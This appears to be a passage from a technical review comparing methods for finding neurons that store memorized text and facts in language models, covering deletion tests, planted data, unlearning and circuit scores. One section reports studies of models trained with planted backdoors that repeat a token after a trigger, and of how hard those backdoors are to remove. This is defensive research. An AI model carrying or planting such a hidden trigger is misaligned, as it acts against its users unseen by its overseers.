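The deletion test, DEL, uses text that the models had already memorized. For each Pythia model, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages from the training data for which the model, given a 32-token prompt, could produce the next 48 tokens almost word for word. For GPT-2 XL, whose training data isn't public, they searched by hand and found 105, including poems, software licences and the signs of the zodiac. They set aside five passages per model for tuning.

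Nobody knows which neurons hold these passages, so the test measures the damage from switching neurons off. The researchers set the top-ranked 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of neurons in each layer to zero, except in the bottom layer, where dropping neurons harms all passages alike. They then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in the target passage and in the other memorized passages. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in per cent, with 0.5 per cent of the neurons off, for the target passage before the slash and the other passages after it.

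| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Removing the neurons chosen by the masks again lowered accuracy on the target the most, and removing those chosen by integrated gradients lowered accuracy on other passages the least. Activations was the least selective method in all three models. In Pythia 6.9B, removing its neurons lowered accuracy on the target only about three times as much as on the other passages, compared with almost seven times for integrated gradients.

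This comparison is slightly unfair to the masks, because a method that barely harms the target also tends to do little harm elsewhere. With only 0.1 per cent of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete cut accuracy by 29.2 per cent on the target and 3.8 per cent on the others, which is about as selective as integrated gradients was with five times as many neurons. In Pythia 2.8B, integrated gradients was still clearly more selective even when damage to the target was similar.

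Both masks beat Zero-Out in DEL, even though Zero-Out scores neurons by the effect of switching them off. Chang and colleagues infer that the effects of dropping single neurons don't reliably predict the effect of dropping many at once, and they suggest that masks do better because their values for many neurons are learned together.

Some of the damage to other passages depended on what they were about. In GPT-2 XL, dropping the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and the methods repeatedly identified a small set of neurons as responsible for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Such neurons might serve a kind of content, as a relation neuron would. The overlap could also come from imprecise methods or, for some of the famous quotations that share neurons, from their appearing together on web pages. Chang and colleagues leave the question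 open.

### How far the two tests agree

Chang and colleagues conclude that INJ and DEL rank the five methods in the same order: Hard Concrete first, slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and integrated gradients, and Activations last. This order is roughly right, but it doesn't hold for every model. On the Pythia models, Activations ranked above integrated gradients in INJ with 0.1 per cent planted, but below them in DEL. Zero-Out did more damage than integrated gradients in GPT-2 XL and less in Pythia 2.8B.

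The advantage of masks over integrated gradients is much better supported. Hard Concrete was significantly better than integrated gradients in 23 of 24 INJ comparisons and all six DEL comparisons. Slimming was significantly better in all 24 INJ comparisons and five of the six DEL comparisons. The team didn't run significance tests between the gradient, activation and ablation scores, and the order of those three varies across the results.

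The agreement matters because planted storage is artificial. Ordinary training can change all the weights, including the input vectors that decide when a neuron fires. INJ changes only the output vectors, and it picks neurons regardless of whether they fire on the sentence. Katz and colleagues' derivation implies that a neuron with almost no activation gets almost no update, so some of the chosen neurons may store nothing about the sentence. A method that correctly skips these neurons still loses recall. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained weights may not contribute, and they planted the smaller share of neurons partly to reduce this problem.

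The masks did best in both INJ and DEL. This is decent evidence that their advantage isn't a product of the planting, because success in INJ would be a poor guide to DEL if planted storage were completely unlike natural storage. The masks find roughly half of the neurons behind a planted memory, but they may not find as large a share of those behind a natural one. Both tests also use the exact wording of a single text, so a method could do well in both by finding neurons for particular word sequences.

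### What carries over to relations

Neither test involves relations. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorizing a passage from knowing a fact, which a model should be able to express in different words. Each INJ model learns one sentence, so even a ranking with perfect recall would identify only the neurons for that sentence, which are closer to knowledge neurons than to relation neurons.

The case for judging neurons jointly probably applies to relations in Llama 2, since they also seemed to depend on many neurons at once. The poor results for Activations are less applicable, because neither test includes a score like Liu and colleagues' average precision, which compares a neuron's activity across relations.

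A relation version of INJ would plant the names of 100 companies' chief executives in one set of neurons and the locations of the same companies' headquarters in another. A good ranking for company_ceo should recover the first set from prompts about some of the companies, and switching those neurons off should make the model worse at naming the chief executives of the rest. This would test only whether a method can find a relation's neurons when they exist, because the experimenter would have created them.

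### Later tests with planted data

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) tried the same five methods on small GPT-2-style models in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*. They controlled what the models memorized but not where the models stored it. Some training sequences contained *noise*, small random changes to their tokens. Others contained a *backdoor*, a trigger after which the rest of the sequence repeats a single token. The table gives the percentage of these sequences that four-layer models still reproduced after losing the selected neurons.

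| Method | Number sequences, noise | Number sequences, backdoor | Wikipedia text, noise | Wikipedia text, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 100 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Slimming | 3.0 | 25.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Zero-Out | 29.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On number sequences, Activations and integrated gradients removed the most and Zero-Out the least, a very different order from the one in INJ. But on the noise task, Activations also lowered accuracy on normal sequences from 97.0 to 87.4 per cent, while Hard Concrete lowered it only to 94.7. If the methods dropped different numbers of neurons, that would explain part of the difference.

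All five methods failed on the backdoor in Wikipedia text, and *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports the same failure for four of them. This is worrying for relation searches because a backdoor is a rule that applies to many sequences, and in that respect it resembles a relation more than a memorized passage does.

Sakarvadia and colleagues had more success with BalancedSubnet, which masks individual weights, with a penalty for selecting those needed for other text. It removed the backdoor completely, although perplexity on normal text rose from 63 to 72. Without the penalty, the same kind of mask left 97 per cent of the backdoor sequences in place and raised perplexity to 110. The equivalent for company_ceo would be a mask with a penalty for selecting weights needed for company_hq.

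In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts more naturally. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on texts about 1,200 invented people in six groups. Each group's texts could change only its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, while ordinary text in the same training run could change every weight. The test can't be used to grade neuron rankings, because a neuron has thousands of weights and will include some assigned to every group.

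Its purpose is to grade *unlearning* methods, which are meant to make a model forget something. Boglioni and colleagues measured whether each method mainly changed the weights that held the information, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A method given the locations of those weights in advance scored 0.915, although SimNPO made the model forget almost as well.

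A model can therefore stop giving an answer without any targeted change to the weights that store it. This problem could affect any deletion test, although DEL is less exposed because it only switches neurons off, which gives a method fewer ways to suppress an answer than retraining does. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, also found that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one fixed set of weights. A naturally learned fact may have no single correct location for a ranking to find, in which case INJ is a better-defined problem than locating facts in real models.

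### What the Hubble models make possible

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released open models trained on data with planted texts, but they did not set where in the network those texts would be stored. (This is a different group from the one that traced relation words in GPT-2 XL.) The main set has eight models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training data. Each "perturbed" model has a "standard" counterpart trained in the same way without the added texts. The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller datasets use fewer levels.

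The added texts include biographies with nine attributes, such as birthplace, university and occupation. They therefore provide several relations for the same people, which are needed to search for relation neurons. A researcher could rank neurons for "university" in the perturbed model, repeat the ranking in its twin, and use the biographies that never appeared in training as a further control.

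The random counts would also allow a better test of Liu and colleagues' suspicion that frequent facts survive ablation more often. Elsewhere, common facts may differ from rare ones in ways besides frequency, but the common biographies in Hubble were chosen at random. The comparison would still have to account for the model's confidence.

Six more models received the added texts during only part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model no longer showed signs of having memorized them. Checkpoints from these runs would let researchers see whether a fact's highest-ranked neurons lose their effect as the model forgets it.

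The biographies have weaknesses as test material. They follow a template, and the researchers chose names to suit nationalities, so a model can guess some answers from the name. Recall also depends on how much of the biography the prompt supplies. After 16 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100 per cent accurate when given most of the biography, but much less accurate when given only the name. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies, and at high repetition the larger of these did better on name-only prompts than the model trained on exact copies. The paraphrase models are a better place to look for relation neurons, because a neuron tied to one template would be less useful in them.

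## Agreement between rankings without a known answer

When researchers plant facts in a model, they know which neurons should rank highest. For facts learned in ordinary training, they can only compare rankings with each other or test what the top-ranked neurons do. Both checks can favour a method for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

None of the comparisons in this section ranks neurons for a relation such as company_ceo. Three used parts of speech, languages or the roles of words in a sentence. Two used facts, but one grouped them by type of answer and the other didn't group them. The comparisons are therefore mainly evidence about the ranking methods.

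### Voting on neurons

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six ranking methods in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's representation after a layer, not MLP neurons. For each of 20 parts of speech, such as plural nouns, they ranked the coordinates in layers 1, 6 and 12 and compared the methods' top 10, 30 and 50.

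Two of the methods use activations directly. *Probeless*, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, takes the difference between a neuron's average value on words with the label and its average on other words. *IoU* (intersection over union) divides the number of words that have the label and activate the neuron above a threshold by the number that meet at least one of these conditions.

The other four methods train a classifier to predict the label. Three of these classifiers are linear and rank neurons by the size of their weights wᵢ. In training, they minimize

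prediction error + λ₁ · Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂ · Σwᵢ²

*Lasso* uses only the first penalty, which pushes most weights to zero and leaves a few neurons with large weights. *Ridge* uses only the second, which spreads the weight over groups of correlated neurons. *LCA* uses both. The *Gaussian* method assumes that activations are normally distributed and adds neurons to its list one at a time, choosing whichever improves prediction most.

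All six methods measure how well an observer can read the label from a neuron. None uses ablation or the gradient of the model's output, so agreement among them is no evidence of how gradient and ablation rankings compare.

Fan and colleagues assume that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. They score each method by its agreement with the others in two ways. For *AvgOverlap*, they compare the method's list of neurons with each other method's list, divide the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either, and average the results. For *NeuronVote*, they give points to the top neurons on the other methods' lists, with the most points for first place. The score is the overlap between the method's own list and the neurons with the most points.

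Here is an invented example with three methods that each select three neurons.

| | Top three neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | a, b, c | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Method 2 | b, a, d | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Method 3 | e, b, f | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Methods 1 and 2 share two of the four neurons that appear on either list, for an overlap of 0.5. Methods 1 and 3 share one of five, for an overlap of 0.2. Method 1's average overlap is 0.35. Its NeuronVote score is based on the other two methods' rankings, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Neuron b gets five points, e gets three and a gets two. Method 1's list includes two of those three neurons, and the two lists contain four distinct neurons, so its score is 2/4.

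Suppose e is the only neuron the model uses. Only Method 3 found it, yet Method 3 gets the lowest score on both measures. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" against a different one. They hope to avoid this by including diverse methods, and they think a method is unlikely in practice to find a completely different set of neurons and be right. But three of their six methods are versions of one linear classifier, and all six could agree on neurons that carry readable information the model doesn't use.

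### How much the six methods agree

In these results for BERT, only the closest pairs of methods share over 60 per cent of their top neurons. The paper's abstract gives that figure for the methods without limiting it to those pairs.

| Pair | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless and LCA | 66% |
| LCA and Lasso | up to 64% |
| Probeless and Lasso | 55% |
| Probeless and IoU | at most 30% |
| Ridge and any other method | at most 29% |
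| Random choice and any method | under 3% |

The average scores are much lower. Probeless had the highest AvgOverlap (0.27), followed by LCA (0.26), Lasso (0.24), IoU (0.16), the Gaussian method (0.09) and random choice (0.02). The headline figure therefore applies to a cluster of three methods, two of which are almost the same classifier.

These percentages are probably the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear on at least one of the two lists, which makes them lower than the top-k overlap used elsewhere in this report. Random lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons out of 768 would have an average top-k overlap of 3.9 per cent. With the larger denominator, the average would be only about 2 per cent, which is closer to the reported figure. If the percentages are calculated this way, a score of 66 per cent means that two lists share about 80 per cent of their neurons, and an average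 of 0.27 corresponds to a top-k overlap of roughly 42 per cent.

Probeless agreed much more with two trained classifiers than with IoU, the other method based on activations. This is a reason to be careful with general statements about "activation rankings". Dai and colleagues ranked by raw activation and Liu and colleagues by average precision, so their lists might not look alike even in the same model.

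Two lists can have no neurons in common and still be equally informative. If ten neurons carry nearly the same information, Lasso may keep one of them while another method selects a different one. Fan and colleagues suspect that correlated neurons are common in the last layers. In BERT, LCA's NeuronVote score fell from 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while the score for Probeless hardly changed.

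Another option is to run one method on different data. Antverg and Belinkov used Probeless to rank neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French, in a middle layer of multilingual BERT. The two lists of 100 shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. An equivalent check for company_ceo would compare rankings from two groups of companies or two sets of templates. This would show whether a ranking is stable, but a method that makes the same mistake each time would also pass.

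### Tests that resemble the ranking

Before Fan and colleagues proposed voting, researchers usually tested a ranking by training a classifier on its top neurons, assuming that high accuracy meant a good ranking. Fan and colleagues measured how well this test works in BERT, averaging over all layers and parts of speech. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Neurons chosen by | Accuracy with 30 neurons | Accuracy with 100 neurons |
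|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 95% | 98% |
| Lasso | 93% | 96% |
| Probeless | 92% | 96% |
| IoU | 91% | 95% |
| Random choice | 81% | 92% |

A classifier can do well with almost any hundred neurons, so the test hardly separates good rankings from random ones. It also favours rankings that come from a similar classifier. The test and Ridge both use a linear classifier, and Ridge came first, although its overlap with every other method was below 30 per cent.

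Antverg and Belinkov had exposed this problem by mixing classifiers and rankings. For 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, they gave each classifier the other classifier's ranking, the Probeless ranking, a random order, and reversed rankings with the worst neurons first. In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. One reason was that the Gaussian classifier could memorize which label went with which word, and it did this well even when the labels were random.

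Changing the neurons inside the model avoids the classifier, but the result depends on how they are changed. For Spanish gender in layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov first ablated the top 50 neurons from Probeless by setting them to zero. The model made errors on only 1 per cent of words, and none of these errors changed the gender. They then shifted the same neurons from their average for one gender towards their average for the other, by up to eight times the difference. The model made errors on 49 per cent of words, and for 37 per cent of words it predicted the right word in the wrong gender. A researcher who had used only ablation would have concluded that the 50 neurons did almost nothing.

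Probeless did best in most of the shifting tests on multilingual BERT. The test moves each neuron in proportion to the gap between its two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same gap. For an attribute with two values, no other list of 50 neurons would move the representation as far in total. Some of the advantage of Probeless may therefore come from moving the representation farther. To rule this out, an experimenter could scale the shifts so that the representation moves the same distance under every ranking.

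Ablation tests similarly favour ablation rankings, because they partly repeat the measurement that produced the ranking. This advantage isn't certain when a test removes many neurons together, as the success of learned masks in Chang and colleagues' deletion test showed. A fairer test would use prompts not used for the ranking and more than one replacement value, such as zero and the mean over other relations.

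### Eight scores for factual answers

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) compares eight neuron scores on factual answers in GPT-2 large and Llama 7B. All eight are *static*, meaning they need only an ordinary run of the model, with no gradients or repeated ablations.

The score they propose is the rise in the answer's log probability when a neuron's output is added to the residual stream:

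log-probability increase = log p(answer | x + aᵢvᵢ) − log p(answer | x)

Here x is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block adds its output. Yu and Ananiadou convert both vectors into word probabilities, skipping all later layers, so the score estimates the neuron's direct effect.

They use a four-word vocabulary to show why the score has to include x and the competing words. Suppose x gives the words scores of (1, 2, 3, 4), so the first word, which is the answer, has a probability of 3 per cent. A neuron that adds (3, 1, 1, 1) raises this to 20 per cent. A neuron that adds (6, 4, 4, 4) has the same effect, because it only adds another 3 to every word's score. If the first neuron fires twice as strongly and adds (6, 2, 2, 2), the probability rises to 64 per cent. A neuron's contribution therefore depends on its activation and on how much it favours the answer over other words.

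Yu and Ananiadou took their test prompts from TriviaQA and used six types of answer: languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. They kept a prompt if the model ranked the correct word in its top ten and above all other words of the same type, which left 1,350 prompts for GPT-2 and 3,141 for Llama. For each prompt, they used each score to select ten MLP neurons, set those neurons to zero and ran the model again.

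They measured the damage with the answer's probability, its log probability and its *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). MRR is the average of 1 divided by the answer's rank, so it is 1 if the answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Lower values in the table mean that the ten neurons mattered more.

| Score used to select ten neurons | GPT-2: MRR | Probability | Log probability | Llama: MRR | Probability | Log probability |
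|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Log-probability increase | 0.201 | 3.4% | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Log probability from the neuron alone | 0.214 | 3.6% | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
| Probability increase | 0.219 | 3.7% | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
| Activation ÷ answer's rank in the output vector | 0.232 | 4.0% | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0% | −3.06 |
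| 1 ÷ answer's rank in the output vector | 0.306 | 5.8% | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1% | −2.49 |
| Length of output vector | 0.363 | 7.1% | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3% | −2.25 |
| Activation × length of output vector | 0.394 | 8.1% | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6% | −2.39 |
| Activation | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |

The proposed score did best on all three measures in both models. Removing the ten most active neurons raised the answer's average probability. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many strongly active neurons promote competing words. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' result in BERT, but both results are limited because neither team subtracted a neuron's usual activation on other prompts.

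The comparison is less impressive than the table suggests, because the three scores at the bottom don't take the answer into account and so had little chance of finding the neurons that support it. Among the scores that do, the proposed score led by a smaller margin. It also most resembles the test, since it estimates how much log probability a neuron adds, and the test measures how much the model loses without that neuron. Yu and Ananiadou list as a limitation that they did not compare their score with gradient and causal methods. Their results are a good reason to include the answer in a score, but they don't show whether a gradient or an ablation would have done better.

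They also found that the choice between probability and log probability affects which layers the selected neurons come from. In Llama (layers 0 to 31), ranking by probability increase selected neurons in layers 23 to 31, and ranking by log-probability increase selected neurons in layers 17 to 31. They traced this to how the answer's probability grows as the residual stream moves from its first state to its last. Log probability rose steadily over the first two-thirds of the path, while probability rose mostly in the final third.

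For example, an early neuron might raise the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, and a late one from 0.2 to 0.4. The early neuron adds 2.3 to the log probability and the late one adds 0.7, but the late neuron's contribution to the probability itself is more than 200 times as large. Two rankings can therefore place neurons from different depths of a model at the top just because they are based on different outputs y.

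### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that trigger them

Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that directly promote the answer *value neurons*. They also searched for *query neurons*, which help to activate the value neurons. They score a query neuron i for a value neuron j by

aᵢvᵢ · kⱼ

This is the dot product of what neuron i adds to the residual stream and the input weights of neuron j. It is large if neuron i pushes the stream in the direction that makes neuron j fire.

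Yu and Ananiadou applied the same idea to units inside attention heads. They found value neurons in the deep layers of both models. The MLP value neurons were activated mainly by attention in middle and deep layers, which was in turn activated by MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers. For each prompt, switching off 100 MLP and 200 attention value neurons cut the answer's probability by more than 99 per cent. Switching off 1,000 shallow query neurons cut it by 95 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for random neurons.

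Rankings of relation neurons could disagree partly because some measure only a neuron's direct effect on the output, while ablation also includes its effects on later layers. For example, a query neuron in a middle layer that responds to "CEO of" and activates later neurons could rank near the bottom by direct effect but near the top by ablation.

To see whether prompts with the same type of answer rely on the same neurons, Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons that were in the top 300 for more than half of the prompts.

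| Shared neurons | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, query | 5 | 51 | 26 | 17 | 104 | 81 |
| GPT-2, value | 48 | 71 | 64 | 57 | 121 | 137 |
| Llama, query | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 44 |
| Llama, value | 13 | 18 | 21 | 23 | 84 | 95 |

But prompts with the same type of answer can ask about many different relations, so the low counts for Llama's query neurons aren't evidence against relation neurons. One of the GPT-2 value neurons promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and other countries, so it could help with any question that has a country as its answer. Months had the most shared value neurons in both models, perhaps because there are only 12 possible answers.

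Yu and Ananiadou tested specificity on whole attention heads. In Llama, removing the top 1 per cent of heads for one type of answer reduced the answer's probability by 48 per cent for that type and by 9 per cent for unrelated types. Languages, capitals and countries shared several top heads. This is decent evidence that some heads specialize in a broad kind of answer, but a head that specializes in places would be useful for many relations.

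### Activation and necessity in language neurons

Researchers looking for language-specific neurons in multilingual models face the same question as those looking for relation neurons, which is whether a neuron that fires selectively is also necessary. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compares two ways of finding language-specific neurons in Llama 2 7B. The older method, LAPE, uses how often each neuron is active in each language. CRANE uses *relevance*, which it computes by working backward from the model's output, dividing the output's score among the neurons in each layer while keeping the total constant.

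Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Their selectivity score combines the performance drop in the target language with the amount by which it exceeds the largest drop in another language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
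| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| English, LAPE | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| English, CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| English, random | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
| Vietnamese, random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |
| Chinese, LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
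| Chinese, random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |

Removing the LAPE neurons made almost no difference, even in the language they were supposed to support. Removing random neurons did more damage. This supports Le and Li's main point that selective activation is weak evidence of necessity.

The evidence for CRANE is mixed. Le and Li report that it beat both baselines in every setting on these tests, but for Chinese it scored lower than random choice. Removing its Chinese neurons also hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese. Removing its Vietnamese neurons hurt Vietnamese most, but also badly hurt English and Chinese. On open-ended questions graded by another language model, CRANE's Chinese neurons had a selectivity of 0.458, compared with 0.142 for random neurons. The same neurons can therefore look specific in one test and unspecific in another.

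CRANE's selection step would also be a poor choice for finding relation neurons. It doesn't select the neurons with the highest average relevance. It selects those whose relevance has a high *kurtosis*, a statistic that is large when a few extreme values stand out:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ ÷ σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance on one prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all prompts. A neuron with a relevance of 1 for one company in a hundred and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron with high relevance for every company, and small, normally distributed variations around the mean, has a kurtosis of 3. The method would therefore rank the neuron for one company above the neuron for the relation.

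### Neurons whose removal helps

A selective neuron can even hinder the model. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a word's role in a sentence, such as the agent, the one who acts, which is the dog in "The dog took a long walk". These roles relate a word to a verb, so they are closer to factual relations than languages are, but they don't involve stored facts.

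They trained four small models and used the main patterns of variation in the MLP activations to find up to 20 role-selective neurons per layer. They set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, trained the model further to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and measured its performance on that role. The table gives the percentage-point change in F1, which here measures how well the model's answer matches the correct words. The model sizes exclude the word embeddings.

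| Neurons removed | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

The time neurons helped with time in all four models. Removing the agent neurons hurt performance on the agent role in the two smaller models but improved it in the two larger ones, where these neurons seem to interfere with the role they respond to. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models develop redundant or interfering representations. Liu and colleagues had reported something similar between relations, where switching off the company_ceo neurons slightly improved performance on company_hq.

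The gain of 14.4 points is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single training run and raised the score on agents from 9.6 to only 24.0. On the questions used for the ablation tests, the largest model had an overall F1 of only 5.4 before any ablation, although it reached 65.8 in the main test after full training. The additional training also came after the ablation, so the model had a chance to adapt. The experiment therefore measures whether a model needs these neurons to learn the task, which may differ from whether a trained model uses them.

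Griffiths and Musolesi report the same trend in GPT-2 and Pythia models, with five runs each and random neurons as a control. This supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The effect is another reason to keep the signs of ablation scores when searching for relation neurons.

### Agreement between whole layers

Gradient, ablation and restoration methods can agree closely when researchers compare layers instead of neurons. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tested this on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right.

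Park and Jo used factual prompts that the models completed correctly. They applied three methods to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject:

- Causal tracing added noise to the subject and restored the original MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers.
- Knockout set the MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers to zero.
- Gradient attribution multiplied each coordinate of an MLP output by its gradient and added up the results.

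Gradient attribution, knockout and causal tracing ranked the groups of layers similarly. The Spearman correlation between gradient attribution and causal tracing was 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Between knockout and causal tracing, it was 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. All three methods pointed to the early and middle layers.

This is much better agreement than studies of single neurons have found, but the comparison is also much easier. Neighbouring groups share nine of their ten layers, so each score changes smoothly from one group to the next, and smooth curves that peak in the same region will correlate highly. The rankings of neurons inside those layers could still be completely different.

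The results also don't locate relations, because Park and Jo corrupted only the subject and measured all three scores at its last token. Tracing the relation would mean corrupting its words instead, as Wei, Yu and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL.

The study also tested whether these layers were the best place to edit a fact. In LLaDA, edit success had a correlation of 0.98 with the causal-tracing scores. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where all three localization scores had fallen. Three methods can therefore agree on where a model recalls a fact without identifying every layer where the fact can be edited.

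## Gradient rankings checked by intervention in recent models

Integrated gradients missed most of the planted neurons in larger models, and the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT could rarely overturn a prediction. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons have looked worse than they are because researchers counted output coordinates instead of hidden units and scored them with a noisy gradient. Arora's team counted hidden units, used a different gradient score, and tested the result on a grammar task and on questions that combine two relational facts.

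### A gradient through a simplified model

Their score is relevance patching, or RelP, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed at about the same time. For neuron i it is

RelP = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) · ∂y*/∂aᵢ

where a′ᵢ is the neuron's activation on a comparison prompt and y* is the output of a simplified copy of the model. To make the copy, the researchers run the real model on a prompt and freeze three things at the values they took: the attention weights, the number by which each layer rescales its input, and the factor between 0 and 1 in the Swish function. Every step is then linear, except for the product of g and u in a gated unit.

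Both g and u depend on the input x, so multiplying x by its gradient counts that product twice, once through g and once through u. If g = 2, u = 3 and the frozen factor is 1, then a = 6, but the total credit comes to 12. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at this step, which gives 6 and keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer.

Integrated gradients use the unmodified model. Arora and colleagues averaged its gradient at ten points, which took ten backward passes, while RelP needs one. In their formula for integrated gradients, only one neuron changes at a time, so with enough steps the method would give the exact effect of patching that neuron, by the identity derived earlier. If RelP still picks better *sets* of neurons, this may be because exact single-neuron effects poorly predict a set's effect, as Chang and colleagues also found with ablation. Ten steps may also be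 too few for an accurate estimate.

The evidence that RelP beats attribution patching, which uses a plain gradient, is uneven. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with measured patching effects on 100 pairs of prompts about choosing the right name. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. But Arora and colleagues found no difference when they tested whole heads and blocks in Llama 3.1 on the MIB benchmark, where both methods had an average error of 0.08. Two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16, and random choice had an error of 0.74.

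### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The grammar task uses beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". The output y is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences, took the top k as the circuit, and tested it on 40 held-out pairs with two scores:

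faithfulness = (y with everything outside the circuit ablated − y₀) ÷ (y − y₀)

completeness = (y with the circuit ablated − y₀) ÷ (y − y₀)

Here y₀ is the output with all neurons ablated, and every ablation is a mean ablation. If y is 4 in the intact model, 3.8 with only the circuit working, 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. The ideal values are 1 and 0. (The second name is confusing, because a low score is good and because Sundararajan and colleagues use "completeness" for something else.)

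Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness measures whether it is necessary. Most of the ablation tests described so far measured only necessity. Using both helps with redundant neurons. In the five-neuron model, a circuit with neuron 4 but not neuron 5 would keep the last term at its maximum, so it would look sufficient for that term. Neuron 5 would still keep the term at its maximum after the circuit was ablated, so the completeness score would show that the circuit had left out a redundant neuron.

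With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. This is a very small share of the total, since Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 hidden units and Arora and colleagues count each unit separately at each token. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well.

The number depends on the replacement value, though. Mean ablation doesn't change a neuron that is equally active on every sentence in the dataset. The 200 neurons therefore account for the difference between singular and plural, and the model needs many others to produce a verb at all. Arora and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with zero ablation and without comparison sentences, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

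The neurons are harder to interpret than their scores. The highest-scoring neuron at the last token of the "secretaries" sentences, in layer 30, has large positive activations on the English word "it" and large negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Someone who looked only at the positive activations would mistake it for an English neuron.

### Neurons compared with learned features

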